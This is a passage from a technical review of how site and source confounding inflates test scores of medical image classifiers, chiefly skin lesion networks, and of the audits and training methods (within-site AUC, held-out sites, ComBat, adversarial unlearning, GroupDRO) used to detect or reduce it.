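There is similar evidence for mammograms. *Mammo-FM* (2025) compared a model pretrained on images from four US institutions with a version pretrained on images from only one of them. The four-institution model had a 13–15% higher AUC for cancer on outside datasets. It was presumably pretrained on more images as well as more varied ones.

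The brain MRI results suggest that pretraining on more varied scans makes a model more useful at new sites without stopping it from identifying a scan's source. Pretraining 3DINO on scans of many organs raised its accuracy on unseen datasets from 0.50 to 0.72, but also raised its accuracy in naming the dataset a scan came from, from 0.79 to 0.95. The two models pretrained only on brain scans did not transfer significantly better than an untrained network. Luu and Tuchinov think that exposure to many scanners and settings may make a model represent contrast consistently, but they had only two models of each kind. Preprocessing also had a large effect, as changing how 3DINO's input images were scaled lowered its score on unseen datasets to 0.62.

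*Atlas 2* (2026) introduces three pathology models that are more robust on average than the earlier models it compares them with. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

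Targeted training after pretraining may improve robustness more than extra images do. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning against differences in stain and scanner raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a similar approach raised the index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with the smallest gains in models that were already robust. Most models ended close to 0.9 and lost little information about the tissue. Because PathoROB's images are balanced, these scores don't measure how much a classifier trained on an unbalanced pool would still gain from recognising the hospital.

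## How pooled test scores hide the confound, and tests that expose it

A random split gives the test images the same link between site and diagnosis as the training images. In HAM10000, MoleMax images rarely show melanoma, so a network that has learned to lower its melanoma scores for them does better on the test. Adding test images narrows the confidence interval but leaves the score inflated.

The test score is a fair estimate of how well the classifier would do on new images from the same clinics, in the same proportions, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises the disease.

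### Same-site and cross-site pairs

The AUC is a share of pairs, each made of one diseased and one non-diseased case, so it splits into pairs from the same site and pairs from different sites. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the split as:

pooled AUC = λ × within-site AUC + (1 − λ) × cross-site AUC

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both cases come from the same site. Bulut's groups were mathematics problems, not clinics. A rebuilt version of a published method for predicting whether a language model would solve a problem had mostly learned which problems were easy. Its AUC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

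A baseline that predicts from the source alone gives every image from the same site the same score, so its within-site AUC is exactly 0.5. In HAM10000, only 26.2% of the pairs of a melanoma and another type of lesion come from the same sub-collection, so cross-source pairs have almost three times as much weight in the pooled AUC as same-source pairs.

The effect on a real network depends on how well it judges lesions. Suppose that it does so equally well in all four sub-collections, that its evidence from the lesion follows a normal distribution, and that it also adds the log odds of melanoma at each source, as Bayes' rule recommends. The HAM10000 counts then give:

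| Within-source AUC | Pooled AUC if the network ignores the source | Pooled AUC if it uses the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A network that uses the source and has a within-source AUC of 0.70 would score higher on the pooled test than a network that judges lesions better (0.80) but ignores the source.

The worst errors also barely lower the pooled AUC. In the 0.70 example, a melanoma from MoleMax would outrank a harmless lesion from another sub-collection in only about one pair in 400. But MoleMax has just 24 melanomas, so such pairs make up 1.2% of the total.

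Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, go further and calculate a separate AUC for every combination of sites, with the diseased cases from one and the non-diseased cases from the other. In their six-case example, the pooled AUC is 0.889, although the classifier performs at chance within one of the two groups. Comparing the AUCs for a pair of sites in both directions helps reveal site effects. In the 0.70 example, melanomas from the current database would almost always score higher than harmless MoleMax lesions, while MoleMax melanomas would almost never score higher than harmless lesions from the current database. A network that ignored the source would have an AUC of 0.70 in both directions.

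An appendix to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the same formula for two groups and notes that a pooled AUC of 1 requires every component to be 1. This applies only to components that exist. When all the COVID-19 X-rays came from one collection and all the others from another, no COVID-19 X-ray could be paired with a non-COVID-19 X-ray from the same site, so an AUC of 1 did not measure performance within a hospital.

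### Averaging over sites

Researchers who report an average within-site AUC have to decide how to weight each site. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) weights each site by its share of the diseased cases. Bulut's formula weights each site by its number of pairs, which in HAM10000 would give Vienna's current database 70% of the weight and MoleMax 4%.

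*Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) tests a model that predicts death after brain injury on 2,081 patients in 35 European centres. It uses the concordance index, a relative of the AUC that also handles survival times. The overall index was 0.80, while the average of the centres' own indices ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on the weights. The paper estimates that the index at a new centre could fall between 0.60 and 0.95. It recommends a method that allows for real differences between centres, and argues that the within-centre index matters most when doctors use a model to choose between patients at one centre, as a dermatologist does when deciding which moles to remove.

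The within-site figure isn't always the right one, however. Michael and Tian, in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, show that either figure can be near chance while the other is near perfect. If some clinics' cameras raise all scores and others lower them, with no relation to diagnosis, a classifier could rank patients well in every clinic and still have a poor pooled AUC. In other cases the difference between groups is real signal. Some of the difference between Queensland and Vienna is real signal, because sun exposure causes actinic keratoses. Which figure to trust depends on why the groups differ, and we can't determine that from the scores alone.

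### An audit of 5,814 mouse skulls

Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, give the most complete worked example. They used a public collection of 5,814 CT scans of adult mouse skulls from 23 studies, including both mutants and controls. They trained one network to separate mutants from controls and another to predict a mutant's gene from 16 labels.

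Both networks did well on an ordinary random split. The first had an accuracy of 0.872 and an AUC of 0.927 on 422 test scans. The second identified the correct gene for 84.8% of 132 mutants, and its mistakes seemed sensible because it often confused genes from the same family. The researchers also took the usual precautions, such as confidence intervals, calibration checks and setting aside uncertain predictions, but none of these would detect a link between study and label.

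Four of the studies surveyed natural differences between mouse strains and supplied 78% of the controls but no mutants. Other studies supplied only mutants. Most of the scans could therefore be classified from the study alone, and a baseline that used only the study reached a balanced accuracy of 0.874, compared with 0.872 for the network.

The network misclassified as mutants 68% of the controls from studies that also held mutants (36 of 53), but only 4% of the controls from the strain surveys (7 of 158). Moving the threshold would not have helped, because the network gave most of the misclassified controls a mutant probability above 0.99. Its AUC was 0.729 in the nine studies that contributed both mutants and controls to the test set, and 0.992 on the remaining scans, where the study alone determined the answer. Most of the mutant-control pairs behind the 0.729 still compare mice from different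 studies, so it is not a within-study AUC.

Schuler and Schuler turned the audit into six checks that need only the recorded provenance and the classifier's predictions:

| Check | Result for the mouse skulls | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulate labels against sources | Each gene label came from a single study, and six were the only label in theirs | Whether the network uses the overlap |
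| Score a baseline that sees only provenance | 0.874 against 0.872 for mutants and controls; 0.720 against 0.848 for genes | How much of the network's own accuracy comes from provenance |
| Score the network within each source | AUC from 0.59 to 0.85 in the three studies with more than five test controls | Whether the remaining signal is the mutation, the scanner or another difference |
| Measure how much probability goes to labels from the correct source | 98.8% on average | Whether the network recognises the source, since one that recognised the genes would do the same |
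| Compare the errors with the labels available at the same source | 18 of 20 errors stayed within the same study and mouse strain; random errors would give about 2 | Whether those errors reflect anatomy or provenance |
| See whether error patterns recur in the validation set | Two patterns reversed | Whether a pattern would hold in new studies |

The fifth check explains why the mistakes looked sensible. Laboratories often study related genes together, so a network that recognised only the laboratory would also confuse related genes. The same could happen in dermatology if a clinic specialised in a group of similar-looking lesions.

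A simpler classifier that used the positions of 94 anatomical points on each skull instead of the images showed much the same pattern, so changing the type of classifier would not have solved the problem.

The mouse collection is an extreme case because every gene label is confined to one study. Schuler and Schuler do not know how sensitive the checks are to a weaker link between label and study, and they set no threshold for when the link is too strong to ignore. They trained each of the two original networks only once, on heavily shrunken scans, so a better network might find more real anatomy, but this would not change the study-only baseline's performance.

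### Source-only baseline and within-site AUC

A skin image classifier needs a slightly different sequence of tests, starting with those that take the least work. The source-only baseline requires just the source and diagnosis of each case, with no images or network. It shows how high a score is possible from the source alone, but not whether a network relies on the source.

The site-only baseline can miss the confound if site records are too coarse. In HAM10000, its AUC is 0.73 when it uses the four sub-collections. If the records gave only the city or practice, the baseline could use only the difference in melanoma share between Vienna (9.9%) and Queensland (15.1%). Its AUC would then be 0.55, and a researcher might conclude that site hardly matters.

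Poor records distort the within-site AUC in the same way. A predictor that used only the identity of the Vienna system that took each image would have an AUC of 0.77 among the Vienna images. "Site" in this calculation should therefore mean the finest division the records allow, including device and time period.

The within-site AUC measures how well the network separates the two diagnoses when the recorded source cannot help. It requires the network's scores and enough cases of both diagnoses at each site. Its main weakness is small samples. A 20% test split of HAM10000 would contain about five MoleMax melanomas, far too few for a useful estimate, so cross-validation over the whole dataset is better. A low AUC may also mean that a site's lesions are hard to classify, as monitored melanomas are. Even a good AUC does not rule out a shift in all of a site's scores, like the one that surgical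 ink caused.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy does react to such shifts, because it depends on the decision threshold. Computing it requires site and diagnosis labels for every test image and a reasonable number of images in each combination of the two.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, applied it to melanomas and nevi from HAM10000 and BCN20000. They built a training set in which four fifths of the HAM10000 images showed nevi and four fifths of the BCN20000 images showed melanomas. The test set had 250 images in each of the four combinations of source and diagnosis. They trained two types of network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, four times each:

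| Network | Gap between best and worst group, linked training set | Gap, nearly balanced training set |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ResNet | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The two training sets were almost the same size (5,000 and 4,742 images), so the number of images does not explain the improvement. The improvement is the clearest evidence so far that classifiers of dermoscopic images use the source when it predicts the diagnosis. However, source and diagnosis were more strongly linked than in the real data. The odds of melanoma were 16 times as high in one source as in the other, whereas the counts by Fogelberg and colleagues imply a ratio of about six for the trunk and limbs of patients over 30.

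Achara and colleagues also trained networks to identify the source, using the nearly balanced images so that the diagnosis could not help much. The networks were right 99% of the time. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a network can recognise a clinic from a dermoscopic image, but the networks only had to tell collections apart, and HAM10000 combines two sites. The images also had different shapes before they were all resized to the same square, so the distortion alone may have been enough to identify the source.

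Worst-group accuracy can also mislead, because some groups are harder than others. The gaps of 0.14 and 0.11 that remained after balancing may reflect harder lesions at one hospital, a leftover shortcut, or both. A network trained on balanced data is therefore a better reference than a gap of zero.

### Holding out a site

A held-out-site test needs at least one site that contributed nothing to training, and it is the only test in the sequence that measures performance at a new site. Images in the ISIC archive have an attribution field, which credits the owner under a Creative Commons licence and often names the hospital. Researchers can group the images by this field across all the challenge years, remove duplicates, and keep whole groups out of training. Splitting by challenge year does not keep the sites separate, because Vienna and Barcelona contributed to more than one year's set.

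The Vienna group in the 2019 set also includes Queensland images, so the two sites stay mixed unless researchers separate them using the original HAM10000 records. It is safest to treat the set's 2,903 images of unclear origin as part of the Sloan Kettering group, so that both fall on the same side of the split.

A good result at a held-out site does not prove that a classifier is free of shortcuts, because the new site may share the bias. For example, a network that treats rulers as a sign of malignancy would do well at any clinic where doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Similarly, if the Barcelona staff used their own MoleMax HD mainly for monitoring, as in Vienna, a network that had learned to classify MoleMax images as benign would score well there too.

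A bad result also does not prove that the classifier used a shortcut. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. The same models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at specialised cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. The patients differed, with malignant tumours in 26% of those at the cancer centres and 10% of the others.

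The disease can also look different at the new site. In one of the mouse studies, the mutants had larger skulls than their controls, whereas in the others their skulls were smaller or about the same size. The network could distinguish mutants from controls in that study when it was part of the training data, but the AUC fell to chance or below when Schuler and Schuler held the study out. The network had presumably learned that mutants have smaller skulls, which was true of several of the other mutations.

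Two comparisons make a held-out result easier to interpret. A network trained on the held-out site's own images gives an idea of how hard that site's lesions are. A network trained on only one of the original sites shows whether pooling helped, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Researchers should also hold out each site in turn, since one site may be unusually easy or hard.

### Sites with only one diagnosis

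Several of these tests fail when a site contributes only one diagnosis. Such a site has no pairs of diseased and non-diseased cases, so its within-site AUC is undefined. For this reason, Michael and Tian restrict their analysis to groups with at least one case of each kind. Matching also fails, because the site has no patients with a different diagnosis to match. Existing statistical tests for confounding, which shuffle the labels within a source or resample the sources for a given label, cannot be used either.

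Holding out a site is only a partial test. The SONIC study of children's moles supplied only benign images with stickers, so a test on it can measure false alarms but not missed melanomas. If a diagnosis appears at only one site, holding that site out also removes every training example of the diagnosis. In the mouse collection, each of the 16 gene labels appeared at only one site.

If other sites contribute both diagnoses, researchers can still compare their false-alarm rate with that of the single-diagnosis sites. This comparison was the most revealing result in the mouse audit (4% against 68%). In a skin dataset, a much lower false-alarm rate on SONIC images than on harmless moles from mixed clinics would be a warning sign, although SONIC's moles are children's and may also be easier to classify.

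If every site has only one diagnosis, as in the first COVID-19 datasets, no reanalysis of the same images can show whether a network has learned the disease or the site. To find out, researchers have to collect images of the missing diagnoses at the same sites.

### Matched comparisons

A matched comparison pairs diseased and non-diseased cases that share a site and other recorded characteristics. It requires good records and a lot of images, because many cases have no match. Badgeley and colleagues matched only the test cases and left their hip fracture network unchanged, which showed how much it depended on the circumstances of the scan. Schuler and Schuler matched the training cases too, which showed how much a network could learn without information about the source.

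The matched dataset had equal numbers of mutants and controls from each combination of study, strain, age group and sex, which left only 924 of the 5,814 skulls, from seven studies. A classifier given only these characteristics now did no better than chance, as intended. The retrained network had an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.79 within the matched groups, so the skulls contain some signal beyond the recorded characteristics. It averaged only 0.63 to 0.65 on studies held out of training.

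Matching cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. The mouse records do not include the scanner, scanning session or litter, so the signal that remains after matching may not come from anatomy. Many skin images also lack a device name. Matching can also discard real evidence. Age affects melanoma risk everywhere, so matching on age removes that information from the comparison.

A careful researcher would match HAM10000 images on the type of evidence behind the diagnosis as well as on the source. This would greatly shrink the dataset by excluding all the MoleMax images without a pathology report, about 3,900 of them.

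### Erased and altered images

Tests on the images themselves come last because they take the most work. Erasing the lesion, as Bissoto and colleagues did, requires outlining each lesion and training a new network on what remains, and it shows only whether the surroundings predict the diagnosis. Altering an image and rerunning the finished network, as in the ink, colour and laterality-marker experiments, shows whether that network uses the altered feature. But each such experiment tests only a cue that somebody thought of, and the network may err on an altered image merely because it looks unlike the training data.

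Some methods try to find the cue automatically. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called OSCAR, which compares three networks: the one under test, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex. For each network, a standard technique estimates how strongly each part of an image influenced the output. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by influence, and takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. It then measures the correlation between the tested network's ranks and the shortcut network's, controlling for the balanced network's. A strong correlation suggests that the tested network relies on the regions that contain the shortcut.

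On face photographs and chest X-rays, this correlation fell as the researchers added training images that broke the link between the shortcut and the label. A probe was much less informative. In face photographs, where the task was to predict hair colour and the shortcut was gender, a probe identified gender from the network's features with an AUC of 0.982 when the link was nearly perfect and 0.972 when the data were nearly balanced. The network's worst-group accuracy was far better with the nearly balanced data.

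OSCAR assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image, which is reasonable for faces, X-rays and aligned brain scans but less so for skin lesions, which vary in size and position. OSCAR also works best when the shortcut is in a particular part of the image. The 2026 study of HAM10000 and BCN20000 used an extension of OSCAR that maps each image separately, then covered the regions that the maps linked to the source. The maps had not separated shortcut evidence from lesion evidence. For the ResNet, covering random regions widened the gap between the best and worst groups by about 15 percentage points, compared with 2 to 6 points for the supposed shortcut regions and 7 to 10 for the supposed lesion evidence. For the vision transformer, all three kinds of covering narrowed the gap slightly.

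The researchers think the source shows up in properties of the whole image, such as colour calibration, resolution and texture. If so, covering regions is the wrong test for a site signature in dermoscopy, and it would be better to change the colour, sharpness or noise of the entire image while leaving the lesion's structure intact.

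## Removing site information by image processing or training

Researchers can try to remove a site signature from the images before training, or leave the images unchanged and train the network to ignore it. Both approaches use existing collections, so they cost much less than collecting new images.

### Correcting the colour

Colour constancy methods estimate the colour of the light in a picture and divide it out. The simplest method relies on the grey-world assumption, which the HAM10000 curators used to check their corrections. The method multiplies each colour channel by a factor that makes the three channel averages equal. If an image has average red, green and blue values of 180, 140 and 130, their mean is 150, so the factors are 0.83, 1.07 and 1.15. Applying them removes the image's pink tint.

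A lamp tints the whole picture in much the same way, so the method can remove a good part of the difference between two lamps. But a large red lesion raises the red average, and the method then removes some of the lesion's own colour. A wide margin of healthy skin also changes the averages and therefore the correction.

Colour constancy does not remove dark corners, rulers or differences in sharpness. Multiplying the blue channel by 1.15 also raises its noise by 15%, which could leave a faint trace of the lamp. Among similar corrections in other fields, matching the brightness of the Parkinson's scans did not make their sites any harder to identify, and stain normalisation of tissue slides helped only modestly.

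### Cropping and segmentation

Segmentation divides a picture into lesion and surroundings, so that a program can erase the surroundings. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (2021) compared classifiers trained on complete images with classifiers trained on segmented ones. The researchers trained networks to separate melanomas from nevi, using either HAM10000 or the 2017 ISIC challenge images, and repeated each training run five times. The table gives the average balanced accuracy:

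| Test images | HAM10000 training, complete | HAM10000 training, segmented | ISIC 2017 training, complete | ISIC 2017 training, segmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training collection | 89.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| The other of the two collections | 58.9% | 61.0% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| PH2 | 63.2% | 84.4% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Two German hospitals | 75.7% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 68.7% |
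| All 688 test images | 66.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% |

Segmentation raised the overall score of the networks trained on HAM10000 by about nine points, but nearly all of the gain came from PH2, where most images have dark corners. It lowered the scores on the German hospitals' images for both training sets. The researchers suspect poor segmentation there, though they had no hand-drawn outlines to check it against.

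To see whether dark corners explained the PH2 result, the researchers cropped the full PH2 images by hand, just enough to remove the corners. The HAM10000 networks' specificity then rose from 30.9% to 65.8%, while their sensitivity barely changed (from 95.5% to 93.5%). The ISIC networks' specificity rose from 85.4% to 89.4%, but their sensitivity fell from 82.0% to 67.5%. These changes are consistent with the networks having learned to treat dark corners as a sign of melanoma. Cropping also alters the resolution and may cut off part of a lesion, so the corners may not account for all of the effect.

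Segmentation can add its own signature to images. When the researchers replaced the program's outlines of the PH2 lesions with a dermatologist's, the specificity of the ISIC networks fell from 82.4% to 63.2%. The lesions were the same, so the networks must have depended on how the program drew its outlines. Two clinics with different segmentation software could therefore get different scores for the same mole.

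Erasing the area around the lesion also lowers accuracy. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC images and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Interactive Atlas. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from site information and artefacts, and some from real evidence such as sun damage. They applied the same replacement to images from the group's 2019 study in which at least 70% of the picture was already blacked out. The AUC there fell from 0.711 to 0.598, so those networks had relied mostly on the strip of skin that was still visible.

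Cropping and segmentation do not change the pixels inside the lesion, which still carry the colour, sharpness and noise produced by the imaging device, as well as any hairs or bubbles over the lesion.

### ComBat and unequal case mix

Statistical harmonisation works on measurements taken from images. The best-known method, ComBat, came from genetics, where it removes differences between batches of laboratory samples, and brain imaging researchers later adopted it. For each measurement, such as the thickness of a brain region or one of a network's features, it assumes:

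measurement = overall average + effect of the diagnosis + site shift + site spread × random variation

ComBat estimates each site's shift and spread for each measurement, then subtracts the shift and rescales the rest. It pulls the estimates for different measurements at a site towards each other, which makes them more stable when the site has few images. Because it adjusts each measurement separately, a site can still be recognisable from the correlations between its measurements.

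The diagnosis term is optional, and leaving it out causes trouble when case mix differs. Suppose that a feature equals 1 in every melanoma and 0 in every other lesion, whatever the device. Melanomas make up 90 of 100 lesions at clinic A and 10 of 100 at clinic B, so the feature averages 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B. ComBat without the diagnosis attributes the whole gap to the equipment. It moves both averages to 0.5, which gives these values (ignoring the adjustment for spread):

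| | Original value | After harmonisation, clinic A | After harmonisation, clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Other lesion | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Across both clinics, the average difference between melanomas and other lesions shrinks from 1 to 0.36. The raw data had no device effect to remove, and the correction created a new difference between the clinics.

Including the diagnosis avoids this, because ComBat then compares melanomas with melanomas and finds no shift. But a new patient has no diagnosis yet, so a classifier would have to train on images harmonised with the diagnosis and score images harmonised without it. Supplying the diagnosis for the test images would leak the answer into them. A new clinic also has to provide a batch of images before ComBat can estimate its shift. If each clinic has only one diagnosis, the equation has no unique solution, because the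 difference between clinics can be divided in any proportion between diagnosis and site and fit equally well.

### Training a network to forget the device

Adversarial unlearning leaves the images as they are and changes the training. An ordinary classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and an output layer, or head, which turns these numbers into a diagnosis. Unlearning adds a second head that predicts the device from the same numbers. Each training step then does the following:

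1. The extractor computes the features of a batch of images.
2. The algorithm adjusts the device head so that it predicts the device better.
3. The algorithm adjusts the extractor and the diagnosis head so that the diagnosis improves while the device head does worse.

If this succeeds, the device head ends up guessing, although it has been trained to do as well as it can.

Step 3 needs a way to measure failure. The method called Turning a Blind Eye (TABE) uses a confusion loss. With n devices and a predicted probability p for each, it is:

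L(confusion) = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

The confusion loss is lowest when every device gets the same probability. With eight devices, a probability of 1/8 each gives a loss of 2.08, whereas 0.93 for one device and 0.01 for each of the others gives 4.04. The extractor minimises the diagnosis loss plus a small multiple of the confusion loss.

The alternative is gradient reversal, which calculates the change to the extractor that would help the device head and then applies it with the opposite sign. This can overshoot, because a head that always mistakes device A for device B has a very high loss, yet its predictions still identify the device. Learning Not to Learn (LNTL) therefore combines gradient reversal with a term that rewards uncertain device predictions. CLGR combines gradient reversal with the confusion loss.

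### Image size as the device label

The second head needs a device label for every training image, but the ISIC archive often lacks one. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used the eight common image sizes as a stand-in for the device. They cropped and resized all the images to 256×256 pixels, so the network had to infer the original size from any remaining traces. They trained on the combined 2017 and 2020 ISIC images, where the device could be a strong shortcut because 18.7% of the 2017 training images show melanoma, compared with 1.8% of the 2020 ones.

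They tested five types of network on five sets of images, three of which contain ordinary photographs taken without a dermatoscope. These are the AUCs with and without TABE for two of the networks:

| Test set | ResNeXt-101, ordinary training | ResNeXt-101, TABE | ResNet-101, ordinary training | ResNet-101, TABE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.746 |
| Atlas, ordinary photographs | 0.616 | 0.674 | 0.606 | 0.541 |
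| Asan (Korean patients), ordinary photographs | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.704 | 0.617 |
| MClass, dermoscopic | 0.853 | 0.908 | 0.877 | 0.809 |
| MClass, ordinary photographs | 0.744 | 0.768 | 0.819 | 0.808 |

Over all five networks, TABE raised the AUC in 18 of 25 comparisons, CLGR in 16 and LNTL in 10. TABE helped ResNeXt-101 on four of the five sets but hurt ResNet-101 on all five, although the two designs are closely related. On the dermoscopic Atlas images, where a dermatoscope's signature should matter most, TABE helped only two of the five networks.

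The paper reports these AUCs without error bars, and some of the test sets are small. Each MClass set has 20 melanomas and 80 other lesions, so an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.06, roughly the size of the gain on the dermoscopic images. Comparing two networks on the same images reduces this uncertainty somewhat. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also chose ResNeXt-101 for their main discussion because it had the best test scores, which favours it. A later table compares its results with the ordinary training scores of a different network, EfficientNet-B3, which makes the Asan gain appear to be 0.380 when the like-for-like gain is 0.089.

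The largest gains came on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the second head does more than remove a dermatoscope's signature. It may have made the network rely less on fine image detail in general. That would still be useful, but it would be weak evidence that the network had been using the device's signature to predict melanoma.

Better evidence comes from a separate experiment by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei on surgical ink and rulers, because they knew which shortcut was present. They deleted the benign training images with ink and added about 20 altered copies of each inked melanoma, then did much the same with rulers. They tested the networks on the 130 Heidelberg lesions that researchers had photographed with and without ink, and pasted rulers onto the plain pictures:

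| Training | AUC, plain (ink experiment) | AUC, with ink | AUC, plain (ruler experiment) | AUC, with rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| LNTL | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| TABE | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| CLGR | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Every method recovered some but not all of the loss, without noticeably harming results on plain images. LNTL worked best for ink and CLGR for rulers, so nobody could have chosen the best method in advance.

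Poor labels also limit these methods. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) applied the same kinds of head to skin tone, using labels from an algorithm that was often wrong. It reports a 14.8% improvement from TABE on the Atlas photographs, but a head trained on such labels may remove something other than skin tone. Attia and Mukherjee tried an automatic measure of skin tone on HAM10000 and abandoned it because many of the "dark" images were dark from shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

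### Seven artefacts at once

Bissoto and colleagues had tried LNTL two years earlier with less success. They labelled seven kinds of mark by hand in the ISIC and Atlas images from the group's 2019 study: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Networks could detect each mark in the ISIC images with an AUC of at least 0.85, but individual marks correlated only weakly with the diagnosis (−0.13 to 0.10). Bissoto and colleagues thought the more likely source of bias was a subtle difference in equipment or procedure that people cannot see.

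They then built "trap sets", in which the marks indicate melanoma in the training images and the opposite in the test images, or the reverse. A network that relies on the marks does badly on the test. They gave the network seven extra heads, one for each mark, and compared it with ordinary training on the same ResNet-18 design:

| Training | AUC, trap test | AUC, Atlas dermoscopic | AUC, Atlas ordinary photographs |
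|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Surroundings replaced by the average image | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Seven LNTL heads | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The heads improved all three scores, but the trap score was still close to chance. More training images and deeper heads did not help. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that seven heads used at once may interfere with each other, and that testing each one separately would have shown which were useful. Their single-head results support this, since adding an ink or ruler head to the device head did not improve performance overall.

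*Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) used a different method from the team's earlier work. It sorted the 2019 ISIC images into more than 90 groups by diagnosis and by which of the seven marks they showed, then trained a network with GroupDRO. GroupDRO reduces the highest average loss of any group, whereas ordinary training reduces the average loss over all images. It therefore penalizes shortcuts that work for most images but fail for a small group.

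On the strongest trap set, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.58 and GroupDRO gave 0.68. The group also altered the test images alone, replacing the lesion's surroundings with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame. This raised the AUC of the GroupDRO network to 0.74 and that of the ordinary network to above 0.72, without retraining. The ordinary network had learned useful features of the lesion, but the marks had overridden them.

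The improvements did not carry over reliably to other collections. GroupDRO helped on PH2, which has dark corners like the training images. Ordinary training was still better on dermoscopic Atlas images, which have different-looking rulers and rarely have dark corners. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to ignore the particular marks in their training groups but did not rely more on medical features.

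In principle, researchers could group images by hospital and diagnosis instead. In their workshop slides, Bissoto and colleagues advise that groups should differ in only one or a few respects, whereas collections such as HAM10000 and BCN20000 differ in patients, devices, marks and diagnoses all at once. Grouping by hospital would still penalise a network for doing badly on a small group such as the 24 MoleMax melanomas, but the network could memorise so few.

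Other training methods aim directly at better results on unfamiliar collections. The method in *EPVT* (2023) beat competing methods on three of four outside skin datasets and came second on the fourth. Mota, Cunha and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Meta Domain Adaptation for Robust Skin Lesion Classification*, report consistent gains from transferring what a network learns from large dermoscopic collections to ordinary clinical photographs. Better scores on outside datasets do not establish that a network has stopped using site information.

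### Editing a model's concepts

In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) let a person choose what the network should ignore. The method groups the images together with maps of the image regions the network relied on, so that a person can spot clusters that share a feature such as a ruler. For each such concept, the researchers collect 70 images with it and 70 without, and find the direction in the network's features that separates the two sets. The network then bases its diagnosis only on scores for 12 medical concepts and the suspect ones. If a user marks a concept as irrelevant, training penalises the network whenever changing that concept's score would change the diagnosis.

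To test this, they made ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 ISIC images in five parts. In each part, every training image of one diagnosis carries a particular mark, while the test images of that diagnosis do not. The accuracy over both diagnoses was:

| Mark and the diagnosis it accompanied in training | Ordinary training | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 83.2% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 75.9% |
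| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Hair, benign | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 62.2% |

For dark corners, the share of melanomas recognised rose from 23.5% to 85.0%. The researchers suggest that the gain for air pockets was so small because air pockets are a minor confound. This explanation is doubtful because the air-pocket network started at nearly the same low accuracy as the dark-corner network. The method may instead have failed to isolate air pockets, which can resemble small cysts inside a lesion.

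The method would be difficult to extend to a whole site because someone has to provide examples of the concept. If the examples were 70 images from each of two dermatoscopes, the two sets would also differ in their patients and diagnoses, so the direction between them would reflect disease as well as equipment.

### Repainting the surrounding skin

*CAMEO*, by Attia and Mukherjee, changes the training images so that the background no longer predicts the diagnosis. It outlines each lesion using a classifier's maps of the pixels that influence its prediction, then keeps the lesion unchanged and paints synthetic skin of various tones around it. Noise too faint to see shifted the maps noticeably for about a quarter of the 3,000 images examined, so *CAMEO* makes extra repainted versions of those images.

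On 342 ordinary HAM10000 test images, *CAMEO* had an accuracy of 83.6%, against 84.8% for a network trained on the same lesions without repainting. The difference could easily be chance. When the researchers changed only the background tone of test images, *CAMEO*'s diagnosis switched in 5.4% of cases, compared with 19.8% for the other network. Over five training runs, *CAMEO*'s accuracy fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points on repainted images, compared with 8.2 for the other network.

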